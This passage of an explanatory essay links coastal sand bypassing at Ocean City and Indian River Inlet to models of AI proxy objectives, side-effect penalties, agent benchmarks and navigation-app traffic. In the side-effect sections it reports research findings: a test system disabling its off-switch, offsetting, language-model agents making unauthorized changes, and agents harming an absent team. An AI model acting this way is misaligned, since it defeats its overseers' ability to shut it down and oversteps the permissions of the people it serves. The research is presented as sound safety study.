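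Leatherman (1983), in *Historical and projected shoreline changes*, attributes the faster retreat to the jetties' interruption of the southward drift, and USGS (2002) describes the case similarly. It is safer to say that an inlet kept open by jetties caused the faster retreat, because nobody has determined how much of the loss an unprotected inlet would have caused over the same 63 years. The distinction matters less for judging the decision to build, since Congress wanted a permanent channel before the hurricane and would presumably have needed jetties to keep one.

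### Returning the sand to Assateague

Sand bypassing means moving trapped sand past a structure to the beaches it would have reached. At Ocean City, it began with a sediment budget drawn up in 1998 by the Corps' Baltimore District, which concluded that Assateague needed sand to offset what the jetties diverted offshore or into the inlet (Laczo, Gomez and Blama, 2013, *Regional Sediment Management for Atlantic Coast of Maryland and Assateague Island Seashore*).

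According to Rosati and Ebersole's figures, Assateague lost 155,000 to 165,000 cubic metres more sand each year after the inlet opened than before. Returning roughly that much each year would bring the island back to its earlier rate of erosion, but would not stop the erosion.

Since 2004 the Corps has dredged sand in spring and autumn from the inlet, navigation channels in the bay and three parts of the ebb shoal. Some of this dredging also keeps the channels deep enough for boats. The dredgers release the sand in the surf zone off Assateague, where waves can carry it along the shore. Corps documents from 2012 and 2013 give the yearly volume as 150,000 to 160,000 cubic yards (115,000 to 122,000 cubic metres).

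Choosing where to release the dredged sand has been difficult. Surveys suggested that longshore transport divided at a point about 6.9 km south of the jetty. Sand placed north of that point could drift back towards the inlet, where the Corps might have to dredge it again. In 2010 the Corps moved one of its two placement areas further south, beyond the dividing point. The longer trip meant a dredger delivered less sand in the same time, so each cubic metre cost more. But when Smith and colleagues analysed surveys from 2008 to 2013, they found no dividing point. There had been one between 2004 and 2008, but not between 1995 and 2002.

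### What the surveys of Assateague found

The Corps surveys 29 lines across the island every year. Laczo and colleagues wrote that the effects of the added sand were "not readily apparent" and that the dredged parts of the ebb shoal were refilling more slowly than predicted. The slow refilling could eventually leave the programme short of sand.

Smith and colleagues found that the Corps bypassed about 506,000 cubic metres of sand in ten operations between 2009 and 2013. That averages 101,000 cubic metres a year over the five years of their budget, a little under two-thirds of the extra loss implied by Rosati and Ebersole's figures. Most of the surveyed island still lost sand, though some of the placement areas gained it. The northern tip also gained sand, after losing it in the two earlier periods. But the tip lies north of the placement areas, and Smith and colleagues attribute its growth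 to sand that crossed the ebb shoal naturally. About 107,000 cubic metres a year crossed this way, slightly more than the dredgers carried.

These surveys did not measure overwash, the sand that storms push over the dunes, so the budget counts it as lost even though it stays on the island. The calculated flow out of the southern end, 380,000 cubic metres a year, is therefore probably too high.

Tracking the sand would be a direct way to learn whether bypassing works. The Baltimore District considered using marked sand grains, weighted ping-pong balls and a single large deposit that surveyors could follow as it spread. It tried none of them because of timing, cost and doubts about whether the results would be worth the money. The surveys therefore can't show what Assateague would look like without the programme, and the island might be losing sand much faster without it.

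The older loss is easier to estimate. The extra loss up to 1996 was about 10 million cubic metres, and a restoration effort that began in 2002 returned some sand. At 115,000 cubic metres a year, bypassing would take 87 years to deliver 10 million cubic metres, but all of the sand it delivers is needed to make up for new losses.

The National Park Service wants Assateague to keep moving and changing, so it would not want all that sand back as a high, fixed dune. Engineers had built a ridge of dunes near the front of the island to guard against a breach. *Restoration of overwash processes creates piping plover (Charadrius melodus) habitat* (Kumer, Carruthers and colleagues, 2013) describes a later project that let waves wash across the island again, which created habitat for this small shorebird. The jetties took away a supply of sand for the island's movement, and a dune alone cannot replace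 that supply.

The programme has also depended on repeated grants. Maryland Coast Dispatch reported one federal award of $1.72 million that paid for another year of work, although the park's head of resource management expected bypassing to continue for two decades.

### How the remedy lapsed at Indian River Inlet

The net direction of longshore transport reverses somewhere north of Ocean City, probably near the Delaware border. At Indian River Inlet, about halfway up Delaware's Atlantic coast, sand drifts north. The inlet used to move along the shore, and storms opened and closed it. In 1939 the Corps fixed it in place with two stone jetties. Sand then collected on the south side while the north side eroded. Route 1, the main coastal highway and an evacuation route, runs along the narrow strip behind the eroding beach.

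Delaware chose a fixed pumping plant instead of visiting dredgers. *The Indian River Inlet Sand Bypass System*, from the state's Department of Natural Resources and Environmental Control (DNREC), describes the plant. A crane lowers a pump into the wet sand beside the south jetty. Water drawn from the inlet turns the sand into slurry, and a pipe carries the slurry over the road bridge to the northern beach. The Corps and the state designed the plant together. It started in February 1990, and DNREC has been responsible for running it since. Its expected output is about 100,000 cubic yards (76,000 cubic metres) a year.

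The plant seemed to work for years. *Beach response to a fixed sand bypassing system* (Keshtpoor, Puleo and colleagues, 2013) uses beach surveys from 1985 to 2008. The northern shoreline had retreated by 10 to 60 metres before bypassing, and it advanced by 10 to 20 metres while the plant was running. The southern beach, which had been sustained by the trapped sand, retreated by 10 to 20 metres. The effect reached about 1.5 km north of the inlet.

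The northern beach responded about a year after the periods of heaviest pumping, which averaged 83% of the design rate. When pumping averaged 56%, its link to the state of the beach was weak. Keshtpoor and colleagues concluded that there is a minimum rate below which other changes hide the effect. This may partly explain why the effect of bypassing was so hard to see at Assateague, where the amount bypassed also fell short of the estimated loss.

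*Modeling hydrodynamics and sediment transport in an inlet-beach system* (2014), a University of Delaware dissertation, reports severe erosion north of the inlet from 2009 onwards, even though the plant was pumping more than its design volume.

The plant then stopped working, though sources differ on when. Spotlight Delaware (2025) traces the failure to damage from Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but DNREC told WBOC, a local television station, that the system failed in 2019. The later date fits better with local reports that it last ran shortly before the COVID pandemic. Dredgers had also stopped replenishing the beach. DNREC's secretary, Gregory Patterson, said it had received no fill since an emergency one after Sandy.

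Between March and August 2024 the sea broke through the dunes twice and pushed sand across the northbound lanes of Route 1, closing them for hours. The state trucked in sand, but Delaware News' *Governor Carney Announces Emergency Repairs to Strengthen the Indian River Inlet Dunes* (2024) reported that much of it had washed away. By February 2025 a dredging contractor had placed 480,000 cubic yards of sand. Hurricane Erin cut up to 14 feet (4.3 metres) from the new dune that August, though DNREC told CoastTV that the dune had protected the road.

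The Corps added another 550,000 cubic yards by November, bringing the total to about a million cubic yards (790,000 cubic metres) along 1.5 km of beach. *Beach rebuild north of inlet complete* (Flood, 2025) puts the cost of the whole effort at $25–28 million. The first batch of sand came from a shoal on the south side of the inlet and the second from the inlet's ebb shoal. Much of the emergency sand had therefore been trapped by the inlet, so the operation amounted to years of bypassing done at once.

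### Repairing the beach and replacing the flow

Patterson doubted that a working plant would have prevented the breaches. The plant can move only 100,000 cubic yards a year, and only if that much sand arrives on the south side, while the emergency work as then planned called for about 800,000. But this compares one year of pumping with a one-time fill. Over the five years from 2019 to 2024, the plant could have moved about 500,000 cubic yards, slightly more than the first emergency batch. However, the severe erosion after 2009 happened while the plant was running well. The most likely explanation is that the beach needed both the pump and an occasional large fill, and went several years without either.

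A DNREC official told Cape Gazette that the plant was a maintenance tool, meant to maintain the beach between large replenishments every eight to ten years. The state's contractors expected the emergency sand to last six to eight years. If roughly 800,000 cubic yards disappear in that time, the beach is losing 100,000 to 130,000 cubic yards a year, so a pump working at its design rate would replace most of the loss but perhaps not all.

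An emergency fill makes up a past shortage, but the jetties immediately start creating the next one. If a structure withholds 100,000 cubic yards a year and engineers add a million once, the fill is gone after ten years and the rate of loss is the same as before. Only yearly bypassing offsets the harm as it happens, and it has to continue for as long as the structure stands. Bypassing alone can keep up with new losses but leave old ones unrepaired, as at Assateague.

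Jetties also work unattended, while bypassing needs a crew, a pump and a budget every year. Boats could still use Indian River Inlet during the years the bypassing plant was idle, so its failure did little harm to the people the jetties served. The failure gradually thinned the beach on the other side of the inlet, but this became urgent only when the sea reached a road used by about 10,000 cars a day.

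Pumping restarted in mid-March 2026 with new electric motors. The state had sold its crane the previous summer, and Cape Gazette's *DNREC to fire up inlet’s sand bypass system in mid-March* (2026) reports that it hired a contractor to supply and run one. The system moved more than 73,500 cubic yards before stopping for the summer, about three-quarters of a normal year's output. *McBride gets $600,000 to keep sand pumping at inlet* (Shull, 2026) describes a federal grant to help keep it running. By 1 October, DNREC was reporting that pumping had resumed (Ferguson, 2026, *DNREC clears 20 tons of storm debris from Delaware beaches*). The current contract ends in May 2027.

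The north jetty is due for repairs soon afterwards. *Indian River Inlet northern jetty to undergo repairs* (Hale, 2026) reports that the Corps has awarded a contract for the work, which will take up much of the summer of 2027. The repairs will prolong the jetty's life, so somebody will have to keep the pump running for longer.

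## A mathematical model of objectives that omit what people value

A jetty widens the beach on one side by trapping sand that the beach on the other side needs. The things people want from an AI system may also depend on a shared resource, such as users' time or a company's budget, so a system can improve one of them by using up what the others need. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this situation mathematically and works out when optimizing an incomplete objective must leave people worse off.

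### The model and its first theorem

The model describes the state of the world, s, with L numbers, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call attributes. Each attribute measures something people value, and more of it is always better. A utility function, U(s), combines the attributes into one overall value.

A lower bound, bᵢ, on each attribute i and a resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limit what is possible. C rises with every attribute, so once the resource runs out, more of one attribute means less of another.

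The designers cannot write down U in full, so they give the system a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J < L. The system then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows. The model allows almost any sequence of steps. In the terms used for coasts, the J attributes are the measured region, and displaced harm is any fall in the other attributes that the system causes while raising the proxy.

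Theorem 1 is that if this process settles at a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lower bound. Suppose instead that some omitted attribute, say well-being, is still above its lower bound at the final state. Lowering it slightly frees some of the resource and leaves the proxy unchanged, because the proxy doesn't depend on well-being. Using the freed resource to increase an attribute the proxy does include then raises the proxy. So the proxy was not at its maximum, and the process had not finished.

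This argument works however much people care about well-being, and it doesn't matter what kind of system does the optimizing.

### A worked example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a service that recommends videos or posts. The service has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is their sum. Attention and screen space are limited, which the model represents by requiring the squares of the four attributes to add up to at most 100. The designers choose the sum of revenue and engagement as the proxy.

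Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the service starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being. The squares already add up to 100. Suppose also that the system raises the first two attributes equally, lowers the other two equally and wastes nothing.

| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy | Omitted attributes | Total value |
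|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| 3, 3, 6.4, 6.4 | 6 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 6, 6, 3.7, 3.7 | 12 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

The total rises at first because each unit of revenue or engagement gained initially means losing only a seventh of a unit of diversity or well-being. That loss grows to one unit at (5, 5, 5, 5) and seven units at (7, 7, 1, 1). By then the total has fallen back to 16, and the proxy has reached 99% of its maximum. Gaining the last 1% lowers the total by almost two more points. Someone watching only the proxy would see steady improvement from 2 to 14.1.

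Theorem 1 does not by itself imply that people end up worse off. If the proxy also included diversity, optimizing it would lead to about (5.8, 5.8, 5.8, 0). Well-being would fall to zero, but the total would be 17.3, higher than at the start.

### When a large loss is certain

Theorem 2 shows that the total must fall if, for every level of value u, the set of states that satisfy the constraint and are worth at least u is compact. Roughly, this means that if you go far enough in any direction, you reach states that are either impossible or worth less than u.

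Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition is equivalent to the following statement. For any level u of overall value, any proxy that omits at least one attribute, and any omitted attribute k, there is a threshold B such that if k's lower bound is below B, fully optimizing the proxy brings overall value to u or lower. So when the condition holds, the eventual loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

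The condition guarantees a loss because the proxy can rise above its value in every state worth at least u. The set of those states is compact, so one of them has the highest proxy. Lowering the omitted attribute k slightly further from that state frees some of the resource for something the proxy includes, which raises the proxy above that maximum. The system will eventually reach a proxy that high, and the world must then be worth less than u.

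Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition that is easier to check. They define an attribute's sensitivity as

sensitivity = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

which is the value gained per unit of resource spent on it. The set is compact if each sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows, provided that U and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute and that raising an attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resource per unit. In other words, diminishing returns are enough, given a few technical assumptions.

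The possible loss depends heavily on the attributes' lower bound. In the worked example the bound is zero, and the total can't end below 14.1. Removing the bound alone would not make the example a case of Theorem 2, because −5 and 5 have the same square, so a negative attribute would use up resource instead of freeing it. If resource use kept falling as attributes went below zero, and well-being could drop to −100, the loss could be far larger.

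### Treating beaches as attributes

In a coastal version of the model, each attribute is the sand on one beach and the constraint is the sediment budget. The proxy for a groin includes only the sand on one beach, so under Theorem 1 the neighbouring beaches should lose all their sand. Real groins usually don't cause a total loss because they fill up and sand starts to pass them, whereas the model assumes that optimization continues to the end.

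The bigger difference is in overall value. If a cubic metre of sand is worth the same everywhere, moving 180,000 cubic metres from one beach to another erodes the first without changing the total value, so conservation of sand implies displacement but not a net loss. On paper, sand could keep moving between the two beaches forever without changing the total, so the set of acceptable states is unbounded and Theorem 2 does not apply.

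There is a net loss only if the sand was worth more where it disappeared than where it piled up. That can happen even if the two beaches are alike, because the first 20 metres of beach may protect a house much better than the next 20. If the sand is worth more where it piled up, the structure produces a net gain, as may have happened at Westhampton Beach.

The constraint is also looser than a sediment budget, since it only sets an upper limit. A system that starts with some of its resources unused can raise its proxy without taking anything from the omitted attributes. The model allows waste, where an omitted attribute falls and nothing else rises. Ocean City Inlet is a physical example, because most of the sand Assateague lost to it ended up on neither island's beaches.

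### Proxies that count everything at the wrong weights

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), accepts both theorems but argues that compactness is the wrong explanation of why proxies fail. Neth's example has two nonnegative attributes, happiness x and beauty y, with the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Overall value is x + y. Optimizing happiness alone leads to about (4.25, 0). If the world starts at (3, 3), its value drops from 6 to 4.25, but if it starts at (2, 2), its value rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. The condition also fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, yet optimizing a proxy can still do harm in such a world.

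Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute starts above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that full optimization leaves people worse off than they were. Actual Balance is easier to believe than compactness, since it requires only that something the proxy omits is important and currently in decent shape. But it is stricter than necessary. The recommendation service doesn't meet it, because the state with no well-being and 5.8 of everything else is better than the start, yet optimizing revenue and engagement lowers the total from 16 to 14.1.

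Neth also objects that the model covers only "subset proxies", which omit some attributes entirely. Designers might instead count everything that matters but get the weights wrong, or they might measure something people don't value, because it correlates with something people do value. Neth shows that Theorem 1 extends to these correlated proxies, because its proof doesn't require people to value what the proxy measures. The theorem doesn't cover proxies with the wrong weights.

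*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, August 2026) studies that case using "tradeoff proxies", which rise with every attribute people value but may trade them off at different rates than people do. Cross and colleagues assume that the set of possible states is bounded. On its outer edge, no attribute can rise unless another falls. They prove that some tradeoff proxy will drive overall value down to a given level or lower if and only if at least one state on that edge has a value at or below that level. This is because, for any state on the edge, one can construct a tradeoff proxy that is highest there.

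The paper's example is an AI agent that runs a restaurant and whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Depending on how it trades them off, the agent may buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely, even though satisfaction is part of its objective and the agent has accurate data on it.

In the recommendation service example, the weights matter even when the proxy includes all four attributes. Giving revenue a hundred times the weight of the others leads to about (10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The total is 10.3, worse than the 14.1 from leaving two attributes out. But in this example, including every attribute at roughly the right weight removes most of the problem. If revenue and engagement get twice the weight of diversity and well-being, the total ends at 19.0, close to the best possible. Their weight has to reach seven times that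 of the others before the gain over the starting state disappears.

Cross and colleagues show even more starkly that a proxy can match people's values, to within any chosen tolerance, on all but a tiny share of possible states and still be disastrous to optimize. One can construct such a proxy by adding a narrow spike at the worst state, so that this state scores highest. They acknowledge that such a proxy is not particularly natural, and that they have shown only that bad proxies exist. To say how likely one is, we would need to know which proxies training tends to produce.

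### Updating the proxy

The total in the worked example peaks halfway, so one remedy is to change the objective before it does damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a person who checks the world at regular intervals and can replace the proxy or switch the system off. Without further assumptions, these checks don't help, because the system could destroy a huge amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the first one. The only safe choice is then to switch it off immediately.

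The model therefore assumes that the system is efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted attributes only as much as needed to raise the proxy. Theorem 3 states that if the proxy consists of the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, any small enough change that raises the proxy also raises overall value. After each small change, the person rechecks the sensitivities and updates the proxy.

In the example, the sensitivity of an attribute is 1 divided by twice its level. At the start this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for the other two, so the original proxy is the right one to start with. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are 0.1 and the person should stop, so the designers' mistake was to keep using the proxy after that.

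Neth points out that this remedy requires people to measure every attribute and know how much each contributes to overall value. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. Neth suggests instead that people stop when things seem to be getting worse and then look for a better proxy, which requires knowing only the direction of change. But this rule can fail if the harm is delayed or something else is causing it, and it works only if the system lets people switch it off. An inspector applying the rule at Westhampton in 1975 would have seen little reason to act, so monitoring after deployment has to cover more than recent trends.

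### Limiting optimization

Designers can also decide in advance not to push the proxy to its maximum. If the recommendation service stopped at 90% of the highest possible proxy, the total would be 18.9 instead of 14.1. The best stopping point in this example is 71%, but designers can't determine that from the proxy.

Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilizers, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the available actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Suppose there are 1,000 possible plans, and one gets the highest score by ruining something the proxy omits. An ordinary optimizer always chooses that plan, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks from the top 100 and so chooses it one time in a hundred. In general, a quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to choose any given plan as a system that picks from all the plans at random,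 so its expected harm is also at most 1/q times as large.

Picking at random among the high-scoring plans works well when few of them are disastrous. It helps much less when most of them do the same kind of damage. If the hundred best designs for protecting a beach all trap sand, one picked at random will still deprive neighbouring beaches of sand.

A related method starts from behaviour that people already trust, called the base policy, and penalizes the system for departing from it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows that if the proxy correlates with the true objective under the base policy, the true objective improves by at least the proxy reward minus a penalty term. A system that optimizes this lower bound therefore avoids doing worse than the base policy. The method can be too cautious. In some cases a better policy exists, but the bound never rises above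 zero, so the method cannot certify the improvement.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a more general case for limits. They study systems that pursue a fixed objective defined only by outcomes. A system acting at random does little harm, because causing a disaster takes competence. An untrained humanoid robot falls over, while an extremely capable one with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to achieve it. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. If the designers limit its capability by the right amount, it avoids catastrophe and still does valuable work.

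The worked example followed the same pattern, in that some optimization raised the total and further optimization lowered it. Coastal engineers limit groins in a similar way by building them low or porous, which also makes the protected beach narrower.

### Penalizing side effects

The most direct remedy is to keep the omitted attributes from changing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the system holds all of them constant, and the proxy correctly measures the value of the attributes it includes, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in overall value.

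In the worked example, fixing diversity and well-being at 7 leaves just enough of the resource to keep revenue and engagement at 1 each. The system can't improve anything, and the possible rise from 16 to 20 never happens. Similarly, if a groin isn't allowed to reduce its neighbours' supply of sand, the beach behind it can widen only if somebody brings in sand from elsewhere.

Designers also can't tell a system to protect attributes that they haven't thought of. Researchers have therefore looked for general measures of impact that don't require a list. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the system's reward at each step:

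task reward − β · d(s; s′)

Here s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Their measure d, called relative reachability, is the average loss in the system's ability to get to other states:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

N is the number of possible states. R(s; x) is 1 if the system is already in state x, decreases with the number of steps needed to reach x, and is 0 if x is unreachable. Suppose a room has 100 possible arrangements, 50 of them with a vase intact, and ignore the number of steps. If a robot breaks the vase, those 50 become unreachable and d is 0.5. With β = 0.2 the penalty is 0.1, so the robot will walk around the vase if the detour reduces its reward by less than 0.1.

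An earlier measure depended only on whether the system could return to the baseline state. It gave the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred, so a robot that had to do something irreversible had no reason to limit the damage. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for breaking more vases, because more states become unreachable.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a broader measure, attainable utility preservation. The designers give the system a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be how well the system could achieve goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

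penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) ÷ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the task reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is based on the idea that an action that greatly affects many unrelated goals probably also affects the things people care about. Five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect in one test.

The penalty counts increases as well as decreases. If it counted only decreases, a system about to be shut down could avoid the shutdown without penalty, since staying on improves its prospects for almost every goal.

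### What to compare with

Both methods need a baseline, and each of the obvious choices creates a bad incentive. The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the system started. This is the same before-and-after comparison that misleads at Fort Fisher. It penalizes the system for changes that would have happened anyway, so the system has a reason to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where the system interfered with a dish on a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it.

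Another possible baseline is the world as it would now be if the system had never acted. This corresponds to the fair test at Fort Fisher, which uses the shore as it would be without the revetment. But suppose a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. In the baseline the vase is broken, so the penalty applies for as long as the vase stays whole. The robot can collect its reward, then end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

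To avoid both problems, researchers adopted the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the latest action with doing nothing at that step. The system is penalized only once for each action and has no incentive to undo a rescue. However, comparing only the next state misses delayed harm. If the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage.

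The usual fix is to forecast what would happen after the action and after doing nothing, then compare the two. The result depends on how far ahead the forecasts extend. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, the system had two steps to disable its off-switch. Comparing one step at a time gave a penalty of 1 for disabling it immediately, because after doing nothing the system could still disable it at the next step. Comparing with an actual shutdown gave a penalty of 250. The version that compared one step at a time disabled the switch. Forecasts in that study extended to nine steps. A forecast for Westhampton that stopped nine years after the first groins were built would have left out the fastest erosion.

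The stepwise baseline also treats displaced harm as normal once its cause is in place. After a groin is built, doing nothing means letting it keep trapping sand, so the baseline includes any further erosion. The builder is penalized only once, when the groin goes up, and has no reason to move sand past it in later years. Attainable utility preservation might even penalize moving the sand, because it counts any change from doing nothing. A baseline without the groin would give the builder a reason to keep repairing the damage, but it would also bring back the problem of the rescued vase.

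The strength of the penalty is also hard to set. In Turner and colleagues' tests, a system with λ above 1 never finished its task. Finishing ended the simulation, which made every auxiliary goal unattainable, so the reward for finishing was 1 − λ. A more fundamental problem is that both methods compare states as the system represents them. If the system's model of the coast ends at the edge of town, the penalty doesn't count changes in what is reachable beyond that edge, so it omits the same beaches as the objective.

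### Tests on language models

The experiments of 2018 and 2019 used tiny grid worlds where a program could calculate every reachable state. Nobody can do that for an AI agent with access to a company's email, but such agents often cause unwanted side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models from early 2026 on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task specified which changes the user had authorized. The agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal.

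The second figure overstates the problem for clear requests. In 45 of the tasks, the request was deliberately ambiguous and the agent was supposed to ask a question first, but the benchmark counted the goal as met regardless. Without those tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change. Such changes were more common when records were linked, as in a recurring series of meetings, than when the target stood alone (22.1% compared with 9.4%). The benchmark measures permission, not damage, so some of these changes may have been harmless or welcome.

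Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation to language models. The original method requires the system to work out how well it could achieve every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose λ and gives no guarantee about how often harm occurs. Overman and Bayati replaced the auxiliary goals with scores from several smaller models that act as overseers. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a safe baseline action. They also adjust λ after every step:

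new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is the harm just observed, α is the target rate of harm and η is the step size. The system becomes more cautious after a violation and less cautious after a safe step.

They tried this on a text adventure game from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which labels unethical actions such as stealing and betrayal. Over ten runs of 100 steps, the violation rate fell from 21.5% without a penalty to 12.7% with a loose target, while the average game reward stayed about the same (54.0 and 55.5). A stricter target lowered the violation rate to 6.2% but also lowered the reward to 39.5, not far above the 35.0 earned by always choosing the safest action.

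Overman and Bayati prove that the method keeps the long-run rate of harm from exceeding the target. The proof assumes that a safe baseline action is always available. The game has no option to do nothing, so they used the action with the fewest violations as the baseline. On an eroding coast there may be no safe option, since people can lose their houses even if nobody acts. The basic method also requires observing the harm after each step. Overman and Bayati show that it tolerates some noise and delay, but it can't respond to harm that nobody records.

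*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) is closer to the coastal cases, because the harm falls on people who are not there. In its experiments, AI agents do favours for one software team that can damage an absent team's work. Penalizing harmful favours cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1% in the cases designed as traps. It also made the agents less helpful, reducing the share of favours they granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. The reduction in harm seems worth the lost helpfulness, but almost a quarter of the trap favours still did harm.

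The same experiments tested giving agents information instead of a penalty. An automatic check reported errors that the agents' earlier changes had caused for others, and one version identified the exact code responsible. The results suggest that this feedback can help agents keep granting favours while finding safer ways to do so.

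## Navigation apps and residential streets

Navigation apps are the AI case closest to the coast, because cars that leave one road have to use another.

An app such as Google Maps or Waze treats the road network as many short segments. It estimates the driving time for each, partly from the phones of people already on it, and searches for the route with the lowest total. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, list the criteria that several providers publish. TomTom's fastest setting aims for the shortest travel time "while keeping the routes sensible". The researchers found no description of Google Maps' criteria.

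The objective is therefore roughly one driver's travel time, and the measured region is that driver's trip. Danger near a school or noise outside a bedroom window doesn't lengthen the trip, so it doesn't count. Delay to residents counts only indirectly, because congestion that delays them also delays the app's users. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, which the textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) defines as an effect of one person's decision on somebody who had no say in it.

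*Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) points out that on long journeys, navigation apps suggest leaving the main road for time savings that are sometimes negligible. When many drivers follow these suggestions, a side street takes all of their traffic to save each of them a few seconds.

### Two roads to the same bridge

Suppose that 1,000 drivers an hour take a highway to a bridge, and that 200 residents make their own trips along a parallel side street. Before anyone has an app, the highway takes 20 minutes and the side street 10. If x drivers divert, the times in minutes become

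highway = 20 − x/400

side street = 10 + 9x/400

The side street slows down much faster than the highway speeds up because it has less room.

| Drivers diverted | Highway trip | Side-street trip | Total for all 1,200 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 min | 10 min | 22,000 min |
| 100 | 19.75 min | 12.25 min | 21,450 min |
| 160 | 19.6 min | 13.6 min | 21,360 min |
| 320 | 19.2 min | 17.2 min | 22,000 min |
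| 400 | 19 min | 19 min | 22,800 min |

The first driver to divert to the side street saves ten minutes and barely slows anyone else. The 160th still saves six minutes, but slows the people on the side street by a combined eight minutes and speeds up those on the highway by only two. After that, each extra diversion increases total travel time. The app keeps recommending the side street because it is still faster for the person asking.

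Drivers stop diverting once 400 have switched, because both roads then take 19 minutes and nobody can gain by switching. Traffic engineers call this a user equilibrium. The side street now carries three times as many cars. Each of the 1,000 drivers has saved one minute and each of the 200 residents has lost nine, so together they spend 800 more minutes travelling than before the app existed.

If every 100 diverted drivers instead shortened the highway trip by 1.25 minutes and lengthened the side-street trip by the same amount, 400 drivers would again divert, but both trips would take 15 minutes and the total would fall to 18,000. The side street would then be the efficient route for many of these drivers, although each resident would still lose five minutes.

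Real traffic may not settle at an equilibrium. In *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020) use a mathematical model to show that when most drivers follow live recommendations, congestion can swing back and forth between roads because they leave the slow one together.

### What simulations of whole cities find

*Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications* (Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen, 2016) divides drivers into app users, who take the fastest route, and others, who know little about small streets. It applies this model to Los Angeles and varies the share of app users. Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018) summarizes the study as finding that total driving time falls but residential streets fill with traffic from the highways.

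Bayen's group at Berkeley also simulated the I-210 freeway through Pasadena, California, and the larger city streets on either side of it. In *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017), travel times on the alternatives became equal once about 17% of drivers used apps, so a shortcut can lose its advantage even when most drivers don't use them. The city streets have traffic lights and stop signs and weren't designed for freeway traffic.

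Cornacchia and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome, raising the share of drivers who follow an app from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. As the share rose, traffic moved onto highways and main roads. These make up about 6% of the network, but their share of carbon dioxide emissions rose from 18% to 36% in Florence and from 10% to 26% in Milan. The people harmed would be those who live beside the big roads, often at the edge of the city.

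Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each study assumes people do without an app. In Thai and colleagues' study, drivers without an app don't know the small streets, so an app will almost inevitably send more traffic there. Cornacchia and colleagues gave drivers without an app imperfect routes by multiplying the travel time of each segment by a random factor between 1 and 5. This scatters cars across minor roads, and the app then concentrates them on fewer roads. Cornacchia and colleagues also asked the apps for routes under typical conditions, leaving out the accidents and roadworks that are most likely to make a detour through a village worthwhile.

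The apps' effect on emissions was also mixed. When traffic was heavy and every driver followed an app, Google Maps and TomTom's services cut emissions in Milan by 19–22%. In Rome the benefits peaked at lower levels of use, and four of the six services raised emissions as use grew further, Bing Maps by as much as 9.1%. A TomTom setting meant to save fuel followed the same pattern as the rest, because it sent too many drivers down the same economical route.

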